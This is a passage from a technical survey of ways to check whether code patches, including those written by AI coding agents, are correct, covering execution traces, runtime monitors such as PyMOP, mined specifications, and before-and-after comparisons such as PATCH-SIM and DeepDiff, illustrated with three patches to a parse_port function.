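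Traces can also be large. Haque and colleagues worked with short programs, but some of their traces had more than 10,000 entries. rr's compressed event data ranged from 0.08 to 19 megabytes per second, and the upper figure is about 68 gigabytes an hour. O'Callahan and colleagues write that storage has not been a concern in practice, but *Lightweight Record-and-Replay for Intermittent Tests Failures* (2019) describes the size of rr's logs as a drawback.

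Most tools therefore filter, for example by recording only certain modules or limiting the depth of calls. Some runtime monitors use trace slicing, which splits a trace into separate ones for individual objects. Filtering requires guessing where the trouble is. If a tool traces only the files that a patch edits, it will miss a failure in another file that relied on the old behaviour, such as the code that passes "0" to parse_port.

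### Logs and reasoned traces

People who build AI agents also use "trace" for the agent's log of its own steps, such as the files it opened, the commands it ran and the text it wrote. Liu and colleagues call this log a trajectory, which avoids the confusion. It shows the patched program's behaviour only where the agent ran the program, often just as test output. A log for Patch B might contain the sentence "negative ports now raise ValueError" and a report of four passing tests. Since the sentence is only the agent's belief, the test report is the only evidence of how the program behaves, and it covers just four inputs.

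A model can also predict a program's execution line by line without running the program. The prediction may look exactly like an execution trace. Haque and colleagues asked GPT-4 for such predictions and compared them with real traces. The whole trace was correct for half of 34 working student programs and for 26 per cent of 38 faulty ones.

Newer models do much better, particularly when they have to support each claim. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 could tell if two patches for the same issue would get the same test results. The model could read the repository and the tests but not run the project's code. In one condition it reasoned freely. In the other it had to fill in a template that required it to state what each patch changes, follow each test through the code, and give a counterexample if the results differed, before drawing a conclusion.

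One pair of patches, from Django, concerned printing years with two digits. The first patch calls `format(self.data.year, "04d")`. When the model reasoned freely, it assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function and judged the patches equivalent. When it used the template, it searched for the definition and found that the same file defines its own `format` function, which expects a date instead of a number, so the first patch crashes.

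On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised accuracy from 78.2 to 88.8 per cent but took 2.8 times as many steps. Most of the gain came from equivalent pairs, where accuracy rose from 78.0 to 93.0 per cent. On pairs with different results, accuracy rose only from 78.6 to 82.9 per cent, so the model still missed about one difference in six, which is the error that matters most to someone looking for wrong patches.

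In a second experiment, the model compared 200 patches written by another agent, half of which were correct, with the developers' patches. It could also read the tests written for each fix. Accuracy was 93.0 per cent with the template, 87.0 per cent without it, and 73 per cent for a simple measure of text similarity. The remaining errors were mostly of three types: the model didn't follow the code all the way, guessed what an outside library does from its function names, or found a difference but wrongly dismissed it.

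Ugare and Chandra suggest using such verdicts in training, where running every patch in its own environment takes a lot of resources and some errors may be tolerable. The verdicts are less useful for deciding whether to merge a patch for an everyday issue, because there is no developers' patch to compare it with. "Equivalent" here means only that two patches get the same results on the given tests, so a perfect verifier would have to classify Patches A, B and C as equivalent.

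Unlike a recorded trace, reasoning about code can cover inputs nobody has run. A careful reader of Patch A will notice, without running it, that "n <= 0" rejects zero. Reasoning is therefore a good way to find inputs worth trying, and one run on "0" then shows whether the reader was right.

### Giving traces to models that repair code

If models make mistakes when they simulate a program without running it, a recorded trace ought to help them fix the program, because they can look up the values instead of predicting them. Adnan and Kuhn calculate that a model that predicts each step correctly 98 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake (0.98 to the power of 50).

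They also compare how much different kinds of feedback can reveal about L, the line that contains the fault. Let τ be the trace, y the output and b the verdict. Since the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict,

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Picking out one of 32 equally likely lines takes 5 bits, and a pass or fail supplies at most one. The inequality limits what a trace could contribute and doesn't guarantee that a model can use it. For a deterministic program, the code and the input already determine the trace, so what it really saves is the work of simulation.

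Experiments on whether traces help language models repair code have had mixed results. Haque and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 faulty programs from three datasets, together with a failing test and, in some prompts, a trace. Adding the trace clearly helped in only two of the six combinations of model and dataset, both with GPT-4. On Java functions with planted bugs, the share of programs repaired rose from 66.2 to 71.3 per cent, but on student programs it fell from 88.4 to 81.8 per cent. In the other combination where the trace helped, asking GPT-4 to work out the execution for itself helped more. Failed repairs tended to go with longer traces on two datasets, though longer traces may simply come from harder programs. According to Adnan and Kuhn, *Do Code Semantics Help?* (2025) also found trace information of limited use.

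Studies from 2026 suggest that the form of the trace matters a great deal. With DeepSeek V3.2, Liu and colleagues' agent solved 74.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified when given trace summaries written by the model, but only 65.8 per cent when given raw traces. The agent they built it on solved 65.4 per cent. Some of the gain over that agent came from a new workflow, since theirs solved 68.2 per cent without any tracing.

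In *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis*, Xiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar experience with an ordinary debugger, which runs a program one line at a time. Their agent spent 29 exchanges with the debugger on one bug without clear progress, and each exchange required a call to the language model. They replaced the debugger with a tool that returns a function call's arguments, executed lines, variable changes and return value all at once. Adding the tool to two existing agents increased the number of tasks the agents solved by 6.2 to 18.5 per cent.

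Adnan and Kuhn compared traces with fresh attempts, because a model that tries again may succeed by luck. They took tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve in six attempts and allowed six more, either with a trace of the first failing test or without feedback. On BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the models solved 299 of 1,014 with a trace and 227 with fresh attempts. (The abstract gives the first figure as 26.7 per cent, but 299 is 29.5 per cent.) With traces of all the failing tests, they solved only 261. On competitive programming problems, they solved 29 of 449 with fresh attempts and 22 with a trace, a difference that could be chance. Adnan and Kuhn suggest, but did not test directly, that failures on these problems usually come from a wrong method or a misread problem, so the trace records a program correctly carrying out the wrong idea.

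All these studies count a repair as successful if it passes the tests, as Patch B does, so they don't establish that traces make patches correct more often. In one of Liu and colleagues' cases, though, a trace did lead to a better fix. A matrix calculation in SymPy failed because a zero matrix had turned into the plain number 0. Without traces, the agent converted the stray zeros back into matrices at the point where the failure appeared. With traces, it followed the 0 back to the matrix addition code, where it had first appeared, and corrected the mistake there.

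## Runtime monitors and the specifications they need

A trace of Patch B on the input "-2" records that parse_port returned −2, but recognising this as a mistake requires a rule about port numbers. In runtime verification, developers write such rules as formal specifications. A tool turns each specification into a monitor, which reads the events of a run one at a time and gives a verdict.

### From a rule to a verdict

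Suppose a developer wants to check that parse_port only returns numbers between 0 and 65535. The developer first chooses the relevant events, here each return from parse_port and its value, and states the rule in terms of them. The tool then generates a monitor from the rule and instruments the program to send the monitor an event at each return. The monitor updates its state after every event. If a returned value is outside the range, the monitor enters a violation state and runs a handler, which is code the developer supplied. In testing, the handler usually just prints a warning with the rule's name and the line number.

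PyMOP, a tool for Python that Shen, Yaseen and colleagues present in *A Generic and Efficient Python Runtime Verification System and its Large-scale Evaluation*, works this way. It can check events as they happen (online) or save them and check them afterwards (offline). Shen and colleagues define a monitor as

M = (S, E, C, ι, σ, γ)

where S is a set of states, E a set of events, C a set of verdicts and ι the state in which the monitor starts. The function σ: S × E → S gives the next state for each state and event, and γ: S → C gives the verdict for each state. The port monitor needs two states, "fine" and "broken". It starts in "fine", moves to "broken" after the first out-of-range value, and stays there.

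The monitor returns "violated" once a call breaks the rule. Until then it returns only "not yet known", because the next call could return a bad value. Some rules can also reach the verdict "satisfied". For example, if the rule is that the program calls parse_port at least once, the first call satisfies it permanently.

Under the four tests, the port monitor reports nothing for any of the three patches. Each patch returns 80 for "" and 8080 for "8080", both in range, and raises a ValueError for "70000" and "-1", which leaves no returned value to check. This is the right result for Patch C, which never returns a number outside the range. Patch B would break the rule on "-2", but no test uses that input. Patch A wrongly rejects "0" by raising an error, but the monitor would miss this even if a test used "0", because the rule covers only returned values.

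More tests would therefore be enough to expose Patch B, but catching Patch A also requires another rule, such as that parse_port never rejects a number from 0 to 65535. A developer could write rules for a particular patch, like the patch specifications of Le-Cong and colleagues, but most research on monitors concerns rules for standard libraries, which apply to many programs.

### Keeping objects apart

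Programs often check whether they have permission to read a file and then open it. In Python, the function os.access does the checking. Python's documentation warns that this pattern creates a security hole, because an attacker may be able to swap the file for another one between the two steps. PyMOP comes with a rule against it. Slightly simplified, the monitor is this state machine:

| State | Next state after a check | Next state after an open | Verdict |
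|---|---|---|---|
| start | checked | start | not yet known |
| checked | checked | violated | not yet known |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

PyMOP found the pattern in mycli, a popular command-line client for MySQL, in a function that reads a password from a file. Shen and colleagues proposed a fix that opens the file without checking first and handles the error if that fails, and mycli's developers merged it.

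A program that uses several files needs more care. Take this trace, where f1 and f2 are different files:

access(f2), open(f1), access(f2), access(f1)

If the monitor ignored the file names, the first event would take it from "start" to "checked" and the second from "checked" to "violated". That would be a false alarm, because the program never opened a file that it had checked. PyMOP avoids this through trace slicing, with a separate slice and monitor for each file:

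| File | Slice | States after each event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | open, access | start, checked | not yet known |
| f2 | access, access | checked, checked | not yet known |

If the program now opened f2, the monitor for f2 would correctly report a violation.

Some rules concern several objects at once. PyMOP has one against changing a dictionary and then continuing to use an iterator over it, which is an object that steps through the dictionary's entries. Consider two dictionaries, d1 and d2, with iterators i1 and i2:

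create(d1, i1), create(d2, i2), update(d1), next(i2), next(i1)

The slice for the pair (d1, i1) is "create, update, next", which breaks the rule, while the slice for (d2, i2) is "create, next", which doesn't. The update event names only a dictionary and the next events name only an iterator, so a tool that kept only events naming both objects would miss the fault.

The general definition handles this with bindings. A binding θ assigns objects to some or all of the rule's parameters. The slice of a trace τ for θ, written τ↾θ, starts empty and grows as follows when an event e with binding θ′ arrives:

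(τ e⟨θ′⟩)↾θ = (τ↾θ) e if θ′ ⊑ θ, and τ↾θ otherwise

Here θ′ ⊑ θ means that θ gives every parameter bound by θ′ the same value as θ′ does. The event update(d1) binds only the dictionary, and the pair (d1, i1) has the same dictionary, so the event belongs in that pair's slice.

### Faults in runs that pass their tests

A runtime monitor can report a fault even when the test passes. *Fine-Grained Analyses for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification* (Jiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Java method that adds up the lengths of the words in a string. The method takes the first word without checking that there is one, but checks before taking each of the others. A test checks that it returns 3 for "ab c", and passes. The method crashes on an empty string, which the test doesn't try. A monitor for the rule "check that there is another word before taking it" still reports the fault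 during the passing test, because the method skips the first check on every input.

The monitor can do this because its rule encodes knowledge about the library that the test does not. The rule applies wherever the program uses the library. Each violation can also replace a failing test when a tool needs one to locate a fault.

To see how often monitors find real faults, Shen and colleagues ran 290,133 unit tests from 1,463 GitHub projects and monitored them against 73 specifications, 55 for Python itself and 18 for widely used libraries. They inspected 240 distinct violations by hand and judged 121 to be bugs, 103 (42.9 per cent) to be false alarms and 16 to be too difficult to assess. They reported 93 of the bugs, and developers confirmed or fixed 44 and rejected 12. Ten of the 28 unreported bugs were deliberate, for example in a test meant to misuse a library.

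"Bug" has a broad meaning here. The largest group of reports, 37 of the 93, comes from a rule against searching for a key in a list when a set would be faster. Another 20 concern programs that use random numbers without setting a seed, the starting value that makes the numbers repeatable. These two rules account for 24 of the 44 confirmed or fixed bugs. Both problems are reasonable to fix, but they are quite different from a patch that returns the wrong answer.

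Monitoring also slows the tests down. With PyMOP's fastest algorithm, tests took 5.8 times as long as usual in the median project and almost 850 times as long in the worst case. The median project normally finishes its tests in 1.1 seconds, so most developers would wait only a few seconds more.

The method of instrumentation also affects what a monitor can find. PyMOP normally replaces a library function with a wrapper that reports the call and then runs the original. With ordinary wrappers it found 742 violations, but an extension that can also wrap the methods of Python's built-in types raised the number to 5,813. When a monitor reports no violations, it may be only because the relevant events never reached it.

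### What a single run can settle

The port rule and the file rule are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Any violation occurs after a finite number of events, and nothing the program does later can undo it. A single trace can therefore prove that a program breaks the rule, but not that it always obeys it, since another run, or a later part of the same run, may still contain a violation.

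Liveness properties, which Leslie Lamport distinguished from safety properties in 1977, require that something good eventually happens. An example is "the program eventually writes its log". A trace can satisfy this property, but no unfinished trace can refute it, because the program might still write the log.

An unfinished trace can never show whether a server "eventually answers every request". If a request is still waiting, the answer may come next, and if the server has answered everything so far, another request may arrive. The rule is therefore not monitorable under the definition Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks gave in 2006, which requires that, whatever has happened so far, some finite continuation would lead to a definite verdict. Adding a deadline makes the rule monitorable. If the server must answer within two seconds, a trace that shows a request still unanswered after three seconds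 proves a violation.

The difficulty disappears once the program has finished. Dawes and Bianculli (2024), in *Checking Complex Source Code-Level Constraints using Runtime Verification*, worked with two companies whose programs ran only briefly. One of their example rules is that whenever the procedure write assigns a value to the variable query, it must eventually call commit. Their monitor checks the trace after the run ends, so it needs only the verdicts true and false. The companies' traces had at most 727 events, and checking one took at most 0.56 seconds. Unit tests also end, so this approach suits a patch to an ordinary function. It is less informative for a server, because a test stops the server when it would normally keep running.

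To check other properties, a monitor must compare several runs. Suppose a program must not reveal anything about a password in its output, and one run with an eight-character password prints "finished in 8 steps". That output alone doesn't show whether the 8 depends on the password. If a second run with a twelve-character password and otherwise identical inputs prints "finished in 12 steps", the two runs together show a leak, assuming that the program is otherwise deterministic. In 2008, Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider gave the name hyperproperties to such requirements, which are true or false of a set of traces rather than of a single trace.

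Checking that a patch leaves other behaviour unchanged raises a similar problem. A trace of Patch A on "0" shows a ValueError, but parse_port should raise that error for many strings, so we also need a run of the old version to show that "0" used to work.

### Violations that a patch introduces

Established projects usually contain many violations already, so monitoring only the patched version gives the reviewer a long list of violations that have little to do with the patch. It is better to monitor both versions and report only the new violations. Legunsen, Marinov and Rosu (2015) first proposed adapting such monitoring to programs that change over time. Legunsen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) then developed and tested a filter for new violations in *Techniques for Evolution-Aware Runtime Verification*.

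The filter describes each violation by the property p, the class c (a unit of Java code) and the line l where the last event happened. A patch can move code to different lines without changing it, so the filter compares the two source files and builds a map m from lines in the new version to the matching lines in the old one. If V₁ and V₂ are the violations in the old and new versions, the new violations are

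V_new = {⟨p, c, l⟩ ∈ V₂ : m(l) is undefined or ⟨p, c, m(l)⟩ ∉ V₁}

A violation is new if its line has no match in the old version, or if the matching line did not violate the same property.

A patch can cause a new violation in code it doesn't change. In Legunsen and colleagues' example, one class passes a list to another, which loops over it. A one-line patch to the first class replaces the ordinary list with a synchronised one, meant for use by several threads. Java's documentation requires a program to lock such a list before looping over it. The second class doesn't, so its loop now violates the rule. Monitoring finds three violations in the new version, and the filter removes the two that were there before.

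Legunsen and colleagues tried the filter on 20 versions each of ten Java projects, with 161 properties. All the tests passed in every version. The average version had 54 violations, but they found only 33 new ones in all 200 versions, spread across 16 versions. Five of the 33 came from flaky tests and could have occurred in the old version too, and another came from an update to an outside library.

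A reviewer could manage that many warnings. However, the 33 are violations, not confirmed bugs, and the versions predate AI coding agents, so the experiment doesn't show how many faulty agent patches the filter would catch.

The filter can also hide an incomplete fix. Suppose someone adds "-2" to the tests for parse_port. The original program returns −2 at line 7, which breaks the port rule. Patch B breaks the same rule at the same line, so the filter discards the violation as old. A reviewer of a bug fix therefore needs to look for new violations and also check that the old ones related to the bug are gone.

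Running all the monitors made the Java tests take 9.4 times as long on average. Legunsen and colleagues reduced this to 1.8 times by rerunning only the tests affected by a code change, skipping properties the change could not affect, and first checking the properties the project had violated before. They checked the remaining properties later in the background.

Their technique selects properties by class, so a change to one method can trigger checks for unrelated methods in the same class. Jiang and colleagues analyse changes to individual methods instead. On 1,104 revisions of 68 Java projects, their tool was on average 1.7 times as fast as the earlier technique designed to miss nothing, and it found 99.68 per cent of the new violations which that technique found.

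### Where the specifications come from

People wrote most of the rules in these studies from documentation. For Java, they looked for statements about what a program "must" or "should" do and turned them into formal specifications. These statements often leave out legitimate exceptions, so they are less dependable than they seem.

Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, in *How Good Are the Specs?* (2016), tested 182 hand-written specifications on 200 Java projects. They inspected 652 violations and could classify 640, of which 530 (82.8 per cent) were false alarms. Only 11 of the 182 specifications led to a real bug. The least useful specification, a popular example in research papers, requires a program to check whether an iterator has another item before asking for it. Of its 154 classified violations, 150 were false alarms.

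One of the specifications, similar to the port rule for parse_port, requires the port number in a Java network address to be between 0 and 65535. The projects violated it twice, and Legunsen and colleagues judged one violation a bug and the other a false alarm.

Some false alarms come from mistakes in the specification. One specification requires a program to flush an output stream (send on any data still waiting in memory) before reading the result. A game library did flush its stream, but through a more general Java type that the specification had left out, so the monitor missed the call. Legunsen and colleagues reported the supposed bug, and the library's developer rejected it.

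The specifications still led to 95 bug reports, and developers had fixed 74 of the bugs when the study appeared. The 2019 follow-up *How effective are existing Java API specifications for finding bugs* reports 76 fixed or accepted. PyMOP's false-alarm rate of 42.9 per cent is about half the Java rate, but this may not mean that specifications have improved, because Shen and colleagues used a different language and different rules, and chose violations to inspect with the aim of confirming real bugs. They also describe familiar causes of false alarms, including rules that are too strict and events that the monitor missed.

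A tool can also mine specifications from recorded runs by looking for patterns. *How Good Are the Specs?* tested 17 mined specifications, and 186 of the 190 violations that the researchers classified (97.9 per cent) were false alarms. A pattern that holds in every recorded run may only reflect the inputs people tried.

Daikon, an early and influential tool of this kind, records the values of variables at points such as the start and end of a function and looks for simple relationships that hold in every run it records. As *Inferring Concise Specifications of APIs* (2019) points out, its conclusions about a function's results depend on an adequate test suite. The four tests for parse_port are a poor basis for such conclusions. The only numbers Patch C returns in them are 80 and 8080, so a tool like Daikon could infer that the result is always at least 80. A monitor for that rule would report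 a violation when Patch C correctly returns 0 for "0", but would report nothing when Patch A raises an error instead of returning a number.

Besides recorded values, a language model can use a test's name and comments to try to infer what the developer meant to check. *FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) uses such inferences to turn a test for particular inputs into a checker for any run.

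Their main example comes from ZooKeeper, a system that helps programs on different computers coordinate. ZooKeeper stores data in a tree, and the method getChildren should return the names of the entries directly below a given entry. An existing test adds a child, removes it and checks that getChildren returns an empty set. If someone breaks the method so that it always returns an empty set, the test still passes.

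FlyCatcher first uses a language model to identify the methods in the test that change the system's state, which here include addChild and removeChild. The model then writes a checker that runs after each call to these methods. The checker keeps its own record of the children, which Souza and colleagues call a shadow state, and compares it with the result of getChildren. After the test adds a child, the record contains one name but the broken method returns none, so the checker reports the fault before the test removes the child.

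FlyCatcher withholds the code of the tested methods when it asks the model for the checker, so that the model doesn't copy their behaviour, including any mistakes. It then tries the checker on other tests and, if one fails, sends the error back to the model for another attempt.

FlyCatcher used Claude Sonnet 4, a model that is now old, to produce 334 checkers from 400 tests in four large Java systems. When Souza and colleagues ran each system's whole test suite, 300 of these checkers also passed. They call these 300 correct, but a checker too weak to detect anything would also pass.

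Souza and colleagues therefore also planted small faults in ZooKeeper. The original tests executed the code containing 1,822 of these faults without detecting them, and adding the checkers caught 26. Of 30 that remained undetected and that they inspected, 18 made no difference to the program's behaviour, which partly explains the low number. The tests never triggered the faulty behaviour of the other 12, so no checker could have caught them.

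Souza and colleagues also measured false alarms by running ZooKeeper and another of the systems, Cassandra, under typical workloads with simulated network faults. ZooKeeper's checkers raised 169 alarms in about 5.5 million calls, and Cassandra's raised none in 37,600. They conclude that false positives are very rare, which is true per call, but they counted all 169 alarms as false, so a developer investigating them would have found no bugs. *How Good Are the Specs?* gives its rates as shares of alarms rather than calls, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

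FlyCatcher also relies on tests that reflect what the developers wanted. Souza and colleagues' experiments used the existing tests of mature projects, but an agent often writes new tests along with its patch. If the agent that wrote Patch A also wrote a test requiring "0" to raise a ValueError, a checker inferred from that test could report a violation whenever a later version correctly accepted port 0.

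## Comparing a program before and after the patch

A monitor needs a rule, and the rules that people write or tools infer are often wrong. For most inputs, the old program's behaviour is a simpler guide to what the patched program should do. People report bugs on certain inputs, which implies that the rest work well enough. A repair should therefore change nothing on any input that the old program handled properly. Running both versions on the same inputs checks this without anyone specifying the correct results.

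### Divergence and witness inputs

Let Obs(P, x) stand for what a tool observes when program P runs on input x. The old version V and the patched version V′ diverge on x if

Obs(V, x) ≠ Obs(V′, x)

and x is then a witness input for the patch.

The definition of a divergence depends on what the tool observes. *DiffTestGen* (Hu, Cadar and Pradel, 2026) compares each test's output, or the error type if the test ends in an error. Two versions that both raise a ValueError therefore count as agreeing, even if the messages differ. It also strips out timestamps, reruns every test on both versions and discards any test whose result changes between runs.

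The table applies this definition to parse_port. "Same" means that the patched version does what the old one did.

| Input | Before the patch | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C | Should it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "" | 80 | same | same | same | no |
| "8080" | 8080 | same | same | same | no |
| "70000" | ValueError | same | same | same | no |
| "0" | 0 | ValueError | same | same | no |
| "-1" | −1 | ValueError | ValueError | ValueError | yes |
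| "-2" | −2 | ValueError | same | ValueError | yes |
| Divergences | | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Patch A diverges from the old version on three inputs, Patch C on two and Patch B on one. A reviewer who assumed that fewer divergences meant a safer patch would choose the special-cased patch over the correct one.

Comparing each patch with the old program on only the first four inputs, which the old program handled correctly, reveals the fault in Patch A but shows no problem with Patch B or C. Patch B fails on "-2", where it behaves the same as the old program but shouldn't. Comparing a patch with the old program therefore finds unwanted changes, but it finds a missing change only if someone already knows that the behaviour on that input had to change.

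The last column of the table comes from reading the issue. A tool that can't do this needs another way to identify the inputs for which the program's behaviour should change, and most of the methods below use test results or crashes.

### From path counts to PATCH-SIM

*The Use of Program Profiling for Software Maintenance* (Reps, Ball and colleagues, 1997) describes a tool for finding code that would fail in the year 2000. The tool counted how often a run took each loop-free path through the code, and these counts were called a path spectrum. The researchers ran a program on data from before and after 2000 and compared the spectra. For instance, a program that stores years as two digits calculates in 2000 that a customer born in 1956 is −56 years old. It then takes the path for a child with a college degree, which no earlier run had taken.

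Reps and colleagues suggest running two versions of a program on the same data to check that a small edit has not changed behaviour in parts of the system it was not meant to affect. *An Empirical Investigation of the Relationship Between Spectra Differences and Regression Faults* (Harrold, Rothermel and colleagues, 2000) tested this suggestion on eight C programs with 108 faulty versions, comparing nine kinds of spectrum, from simple records of which branches ran to complete traces.

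In the seven smaller programs, 8,076 runs gave a wrong output because of the fault. The number of times each branch ran differed between the two versions in all but 469 of these. It also differed in 10,349 runs with the right output, so a difference in branch counts was not reliable evidence of a fault. A trace of the executed statements differed in every faulty run, but also in 122,075 runs with the right output, because it changes whenever a run reaches an edited statement. Recording the complete path instead of branch counts revealed differences in only seven more runs out of 245,087. Tools that compare versions can therefore get most of the benefit from branch counts, which take fairly little overhead to record.

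Xie and Notkin, in *Checking inside the black box* (2004), extended the comparison from paths to the values that a program computes.

Harrold and colleagues always started from a correct program, so any change in its output was a fault. A bug fix, however, has to change some outputs. PATCH-SIM, introduced in *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, allows for this. Tests that passed on the old program should run much as before on the patched one, and tests that failed should run differently.

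The paper's first example is a charting library whose draw method crashed when a chart had no data set. An early repair tool patched this by making the method return immediately, so it never drew anything. The failing test then passed because it checked only that drawing raised no exception. A second test, which had always passed, made the same weak check and still passed. But it had drawn a chart before the patch and drew nothing afterwards, so its sequence of executed statements changed a lot. PATCH-SIM uses this change to get more information from an existing test than the test's assertions provide.

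It measures the change with the distance

distance(a, b) = 1 − |LCS(a, b)| / max(|a|, |b|)

where a and b are the sequences of statements that ran before and after the patch, and LCS is the longest sequence that one can get from both by deleting elements. A distance of 0 means that the sequences are identical. PATCH-SIM rejects a patch if the largest distance on any passing test is at least 0.25, or if it is at least as large as the average distance on the failing tests.

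On "-1", the old parse_port runs lines 1, 2, 4, 5 and 7, while Patch C runs 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. The two runs share four of their five lines, so the distance is 0.2. On the three tests that passed before the patch, the distance is 0, and PATCH-SIM accepts Patch C. Patch A gets the same scores. Patch B scores 0.6 on "-1", and its extra condition at line 3a adds a distance of about 0.17 on "8080" and "70000", which is below both limits. PATCH-SIM would therefore accept Patches A and B too.

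Adding "0" as a passing test would expose Patch A, because the patch's distance on "0" is 0.2, as large as on the failing test. PATCH-SIM does generate extra inputs, but it estimates whether each one should pass or fail by copying the result of the existing test whose run on the old program was most similar. The old parse_port runs the same five lines for "0", "8080" and "-1", so "0" is equally close to a passing test and a failing one, and PATCH-SIM discards it.

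On 139 patches by repair tools that predate today's agents, PATCH-SIM rejected 62 of the 110 incorrect patches and none of the 29 correct ones. Without the generated inputs, it rejected 54. The average distance on passing tests was 0.02 for correct patches and 0.25 for incorrect ones.

It made more mistakes with correct patches that developers had written, rejecting 16 of 194. In ten of these, the patched program behaved almost as before but executed different statements, for example by calling another method that does the same job. Agents can restructure code too, so their patches may cause the same problem. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches*, a 2019 reply, considers the approach promising but criticises the choice of patches and asks for more extensive experiments.

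In *Improving Patch Correctness Analysis via Random Testing and Large Language Models*, Molina, Copia and Gorla object that PATCH-SIM rejects a patch without giving a test that demonstrates the fault. Their tool, FixCheck, takes the test that exposed the original bug, changes an input value and has a language model write new assertions. It produced a test exposing the fault for 62 per cent of a set of incorrect patches written by developers.

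FixCheck works because an incomplete fix often fails on a test similar to the one that exposed the original bug. For about 70 per cent of the incorrect patches that Molina and colleagues collected, the test that reveals the mistake differs from the original test only in its input and assertions. One patch to Jackson, a Java library for converting objects to text, fixed the conversion for an object holding a date but not for one holding a number. Changing "-1" to "-2" would expose Patch B in the same way, if the model wrote an assertion requiring an error.

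### DeepDiff and security patches

Many security bugs crash the program, which gives a tool a clear sign that the old version was wrong. In *DeepDiff*, Sarker and Lahiri (2026) study memory errors in C and C++ programs, such as writing past the end of an array. Each bug comes with an input that crashes the vulnerable program V. They detect crashes with a sanitizer, which adds memory checks to a program and reports an error when one fails.

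They call an input benign if V does not crash on it:

B = {x : V does not crash on x}

A patch first has to stop the crash on the triggering input. Sarker and Lahiri then call it functionally divergent if the original program V and the patched program V′ diverge on at least one benign input in B. They use the term "witness input" only for these benign inputs, because the patch is supposed to change the program's behaviour on the triggering input.

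Their main example comes from OpenSC, a collection of smart card software. One of its functions converts a name to a number and uses the number as a position in an array, without checking that the array is long enough. The developers added the missing check. The conversion returns zero when it succeeds. A wrong patch also adds a check, but it negates this result, so the function rejects every name that converts successfully.

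The wrong patch stops the crash because it makes the function reject the triggering input along with valid names. The project's tests still pass because none of them checks that valid names are accepted. Any valid name is a witness input, since the vulnerable program and the developers' version both create a file for it and the wrongly patched program does not.

#### How the comparison works

DeepDiff identifies the affected function from the crash report or the edits, then adds code that records the value of each variable after the function writes to it. Recording writes in the whole program would take too many resources.

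DeepDiff then normalises the two lists of writes to filter out irrelevant differences. It uses simple rules to recognise writes that involve memory addresses, and it ignores the order of the writes. Some irrelevant differences remain. For example, if a patch to parse_port only renamed the variable n to port, the lists could differ even though the function behaved as before.

The comparison is only useful if the inputs reach the changed code without crashing V. Sarker and Lahiri tried several ways to generate such inputs. The simplest is to alter bytes in the triggering input and keep the variants that don't crash V. Another is to give the language model Claude Opus 4.6 the crash report, the patched code and the triggering input, and ask it for benign inputs.

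A more elaborate method has the model read both versions, without running them, and predict where they will diverge. Each prediction must include a condition on the input, the path each version would take and the resulting difference in behaviour. A second agent turns the prediction into an actual input, and DeepDiff runs both versions on it. Sarker and Lahiri observed that the model invented false inputs and paths much more often when they didn't require predictions to have this structure.

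#### What it caught

The DeepDiff evaluation covered 385 patches that stop the reported crash, 251 of them wrong and 134 right. Running the patched programs on benign inputs and looking only for new crashes or build failures caught 6 per cent of the wrong patches. Comparing the writes on the same inputs caught 64 per cent, but also flagged 18 per cent of the right patches.

| Source of the evidence | Wrong patches flagged | Right patches flagged |
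|---|---|---|
| Altered triggering inputs | 10% | 6% |
| Inputs from a model given the code and crash report | 46% | 16% |
| Inputs from predictions about the same patch | 64% | 18% |
| Inputs from predictions about all the patches | 71% | 30% |
| Predictions alone, without running anything | 79% | 19% |

Running each patch on inputs the model had designed for other patches caught more of the incorrect patches, but nearly a third of the correct ones also diverged on at least one input.

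Almost two thirds of these patches were wrong, so the table understates how much false alarms would matter where wrong patches are rarer. Wang and colleagues estimated that about 11 per cent of the passing patches in their study were wrong. At that rate, 1,000 patches would include 110 wrong ones. A method that catches 64 per cent of wrong patches and mistakenly flags 18 per cent of right ones would flag about 70 wrong patches and 160 right ones, so fewer than a third of the flagged patches would be wrong. Counting a patch as flagged only when the model had given clear evidence of a visible change reduced the false alarms from 18 to 13 per cent and still caught 62 per cent of the wrong patches.

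DeepDiff caught the most wrong patches when it relied on predictions alone, without running any code, but a prediction may be mistaken. The agents turned 3,037 predictions into inputs, of which 2,898 did not crash the old program. The two versions diverged on 1,876 of those (65 per cent). A reviewer who receives only the prediction can't tell whether the versions would diverge. Requiring at least 12 predictions before flagging a patch removed every false alarm but caught only 16 per cent of the wrong patches.

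Reading may also suit these particular patches. Sarker and Lahiri, not an agent, made the wrong ones by mutating the developers' patches, for example by negating a condition, moving a limit by one or replacing a return value. Each wrong patch therefore changes the right part of the code, and its error is small enough for a careful reader to spot.

Real agents often edit code in the wrong place. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 92 bugs that developers had fixed outside the functions active at the moment of the crash. In 64 per cent of these cases, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol edited one of the active functions and still stopped the reported crash. DeepDiff's results don't show how many such patches it would catch.

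#### Benign does not mean correct

A program can handle an input badly without crashing. In another OpenSC bug, when an earlier step returned 0, a function used memory it had already released. If the step returned a negative number, which signals an error, the function ignored it and continued without crashing. The developers corrected the condition, so the function now stops and reports the error. DeepDiff counts this change as a divergence on a benign input, so it flags the developers' own patch. Sarker and Lahiri attribute only 29 per cent of the false alarms to weaknesses in their comparison of writes.

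The same definition would give the wrong answer for parse_port, whose bug never causes a crash. If "-1" is the triggering input, then "-2" counts as benign because the old function returns −2 without crashing. The check would flag Patch C, the correct patch, because it changes this result, and would pass Patch B, which does not.

### Comparing with a reference fix

If the old program's behaviour is partly wrong, one can instead compare a patch with a trusted fix, as PatchDiff does for SWE-bench. Meta's AutoPatchBench does this for 136 security bugs in C and C++ programs. Fuzzing, which runs a program on many partly random inputs, found all of these bugs.

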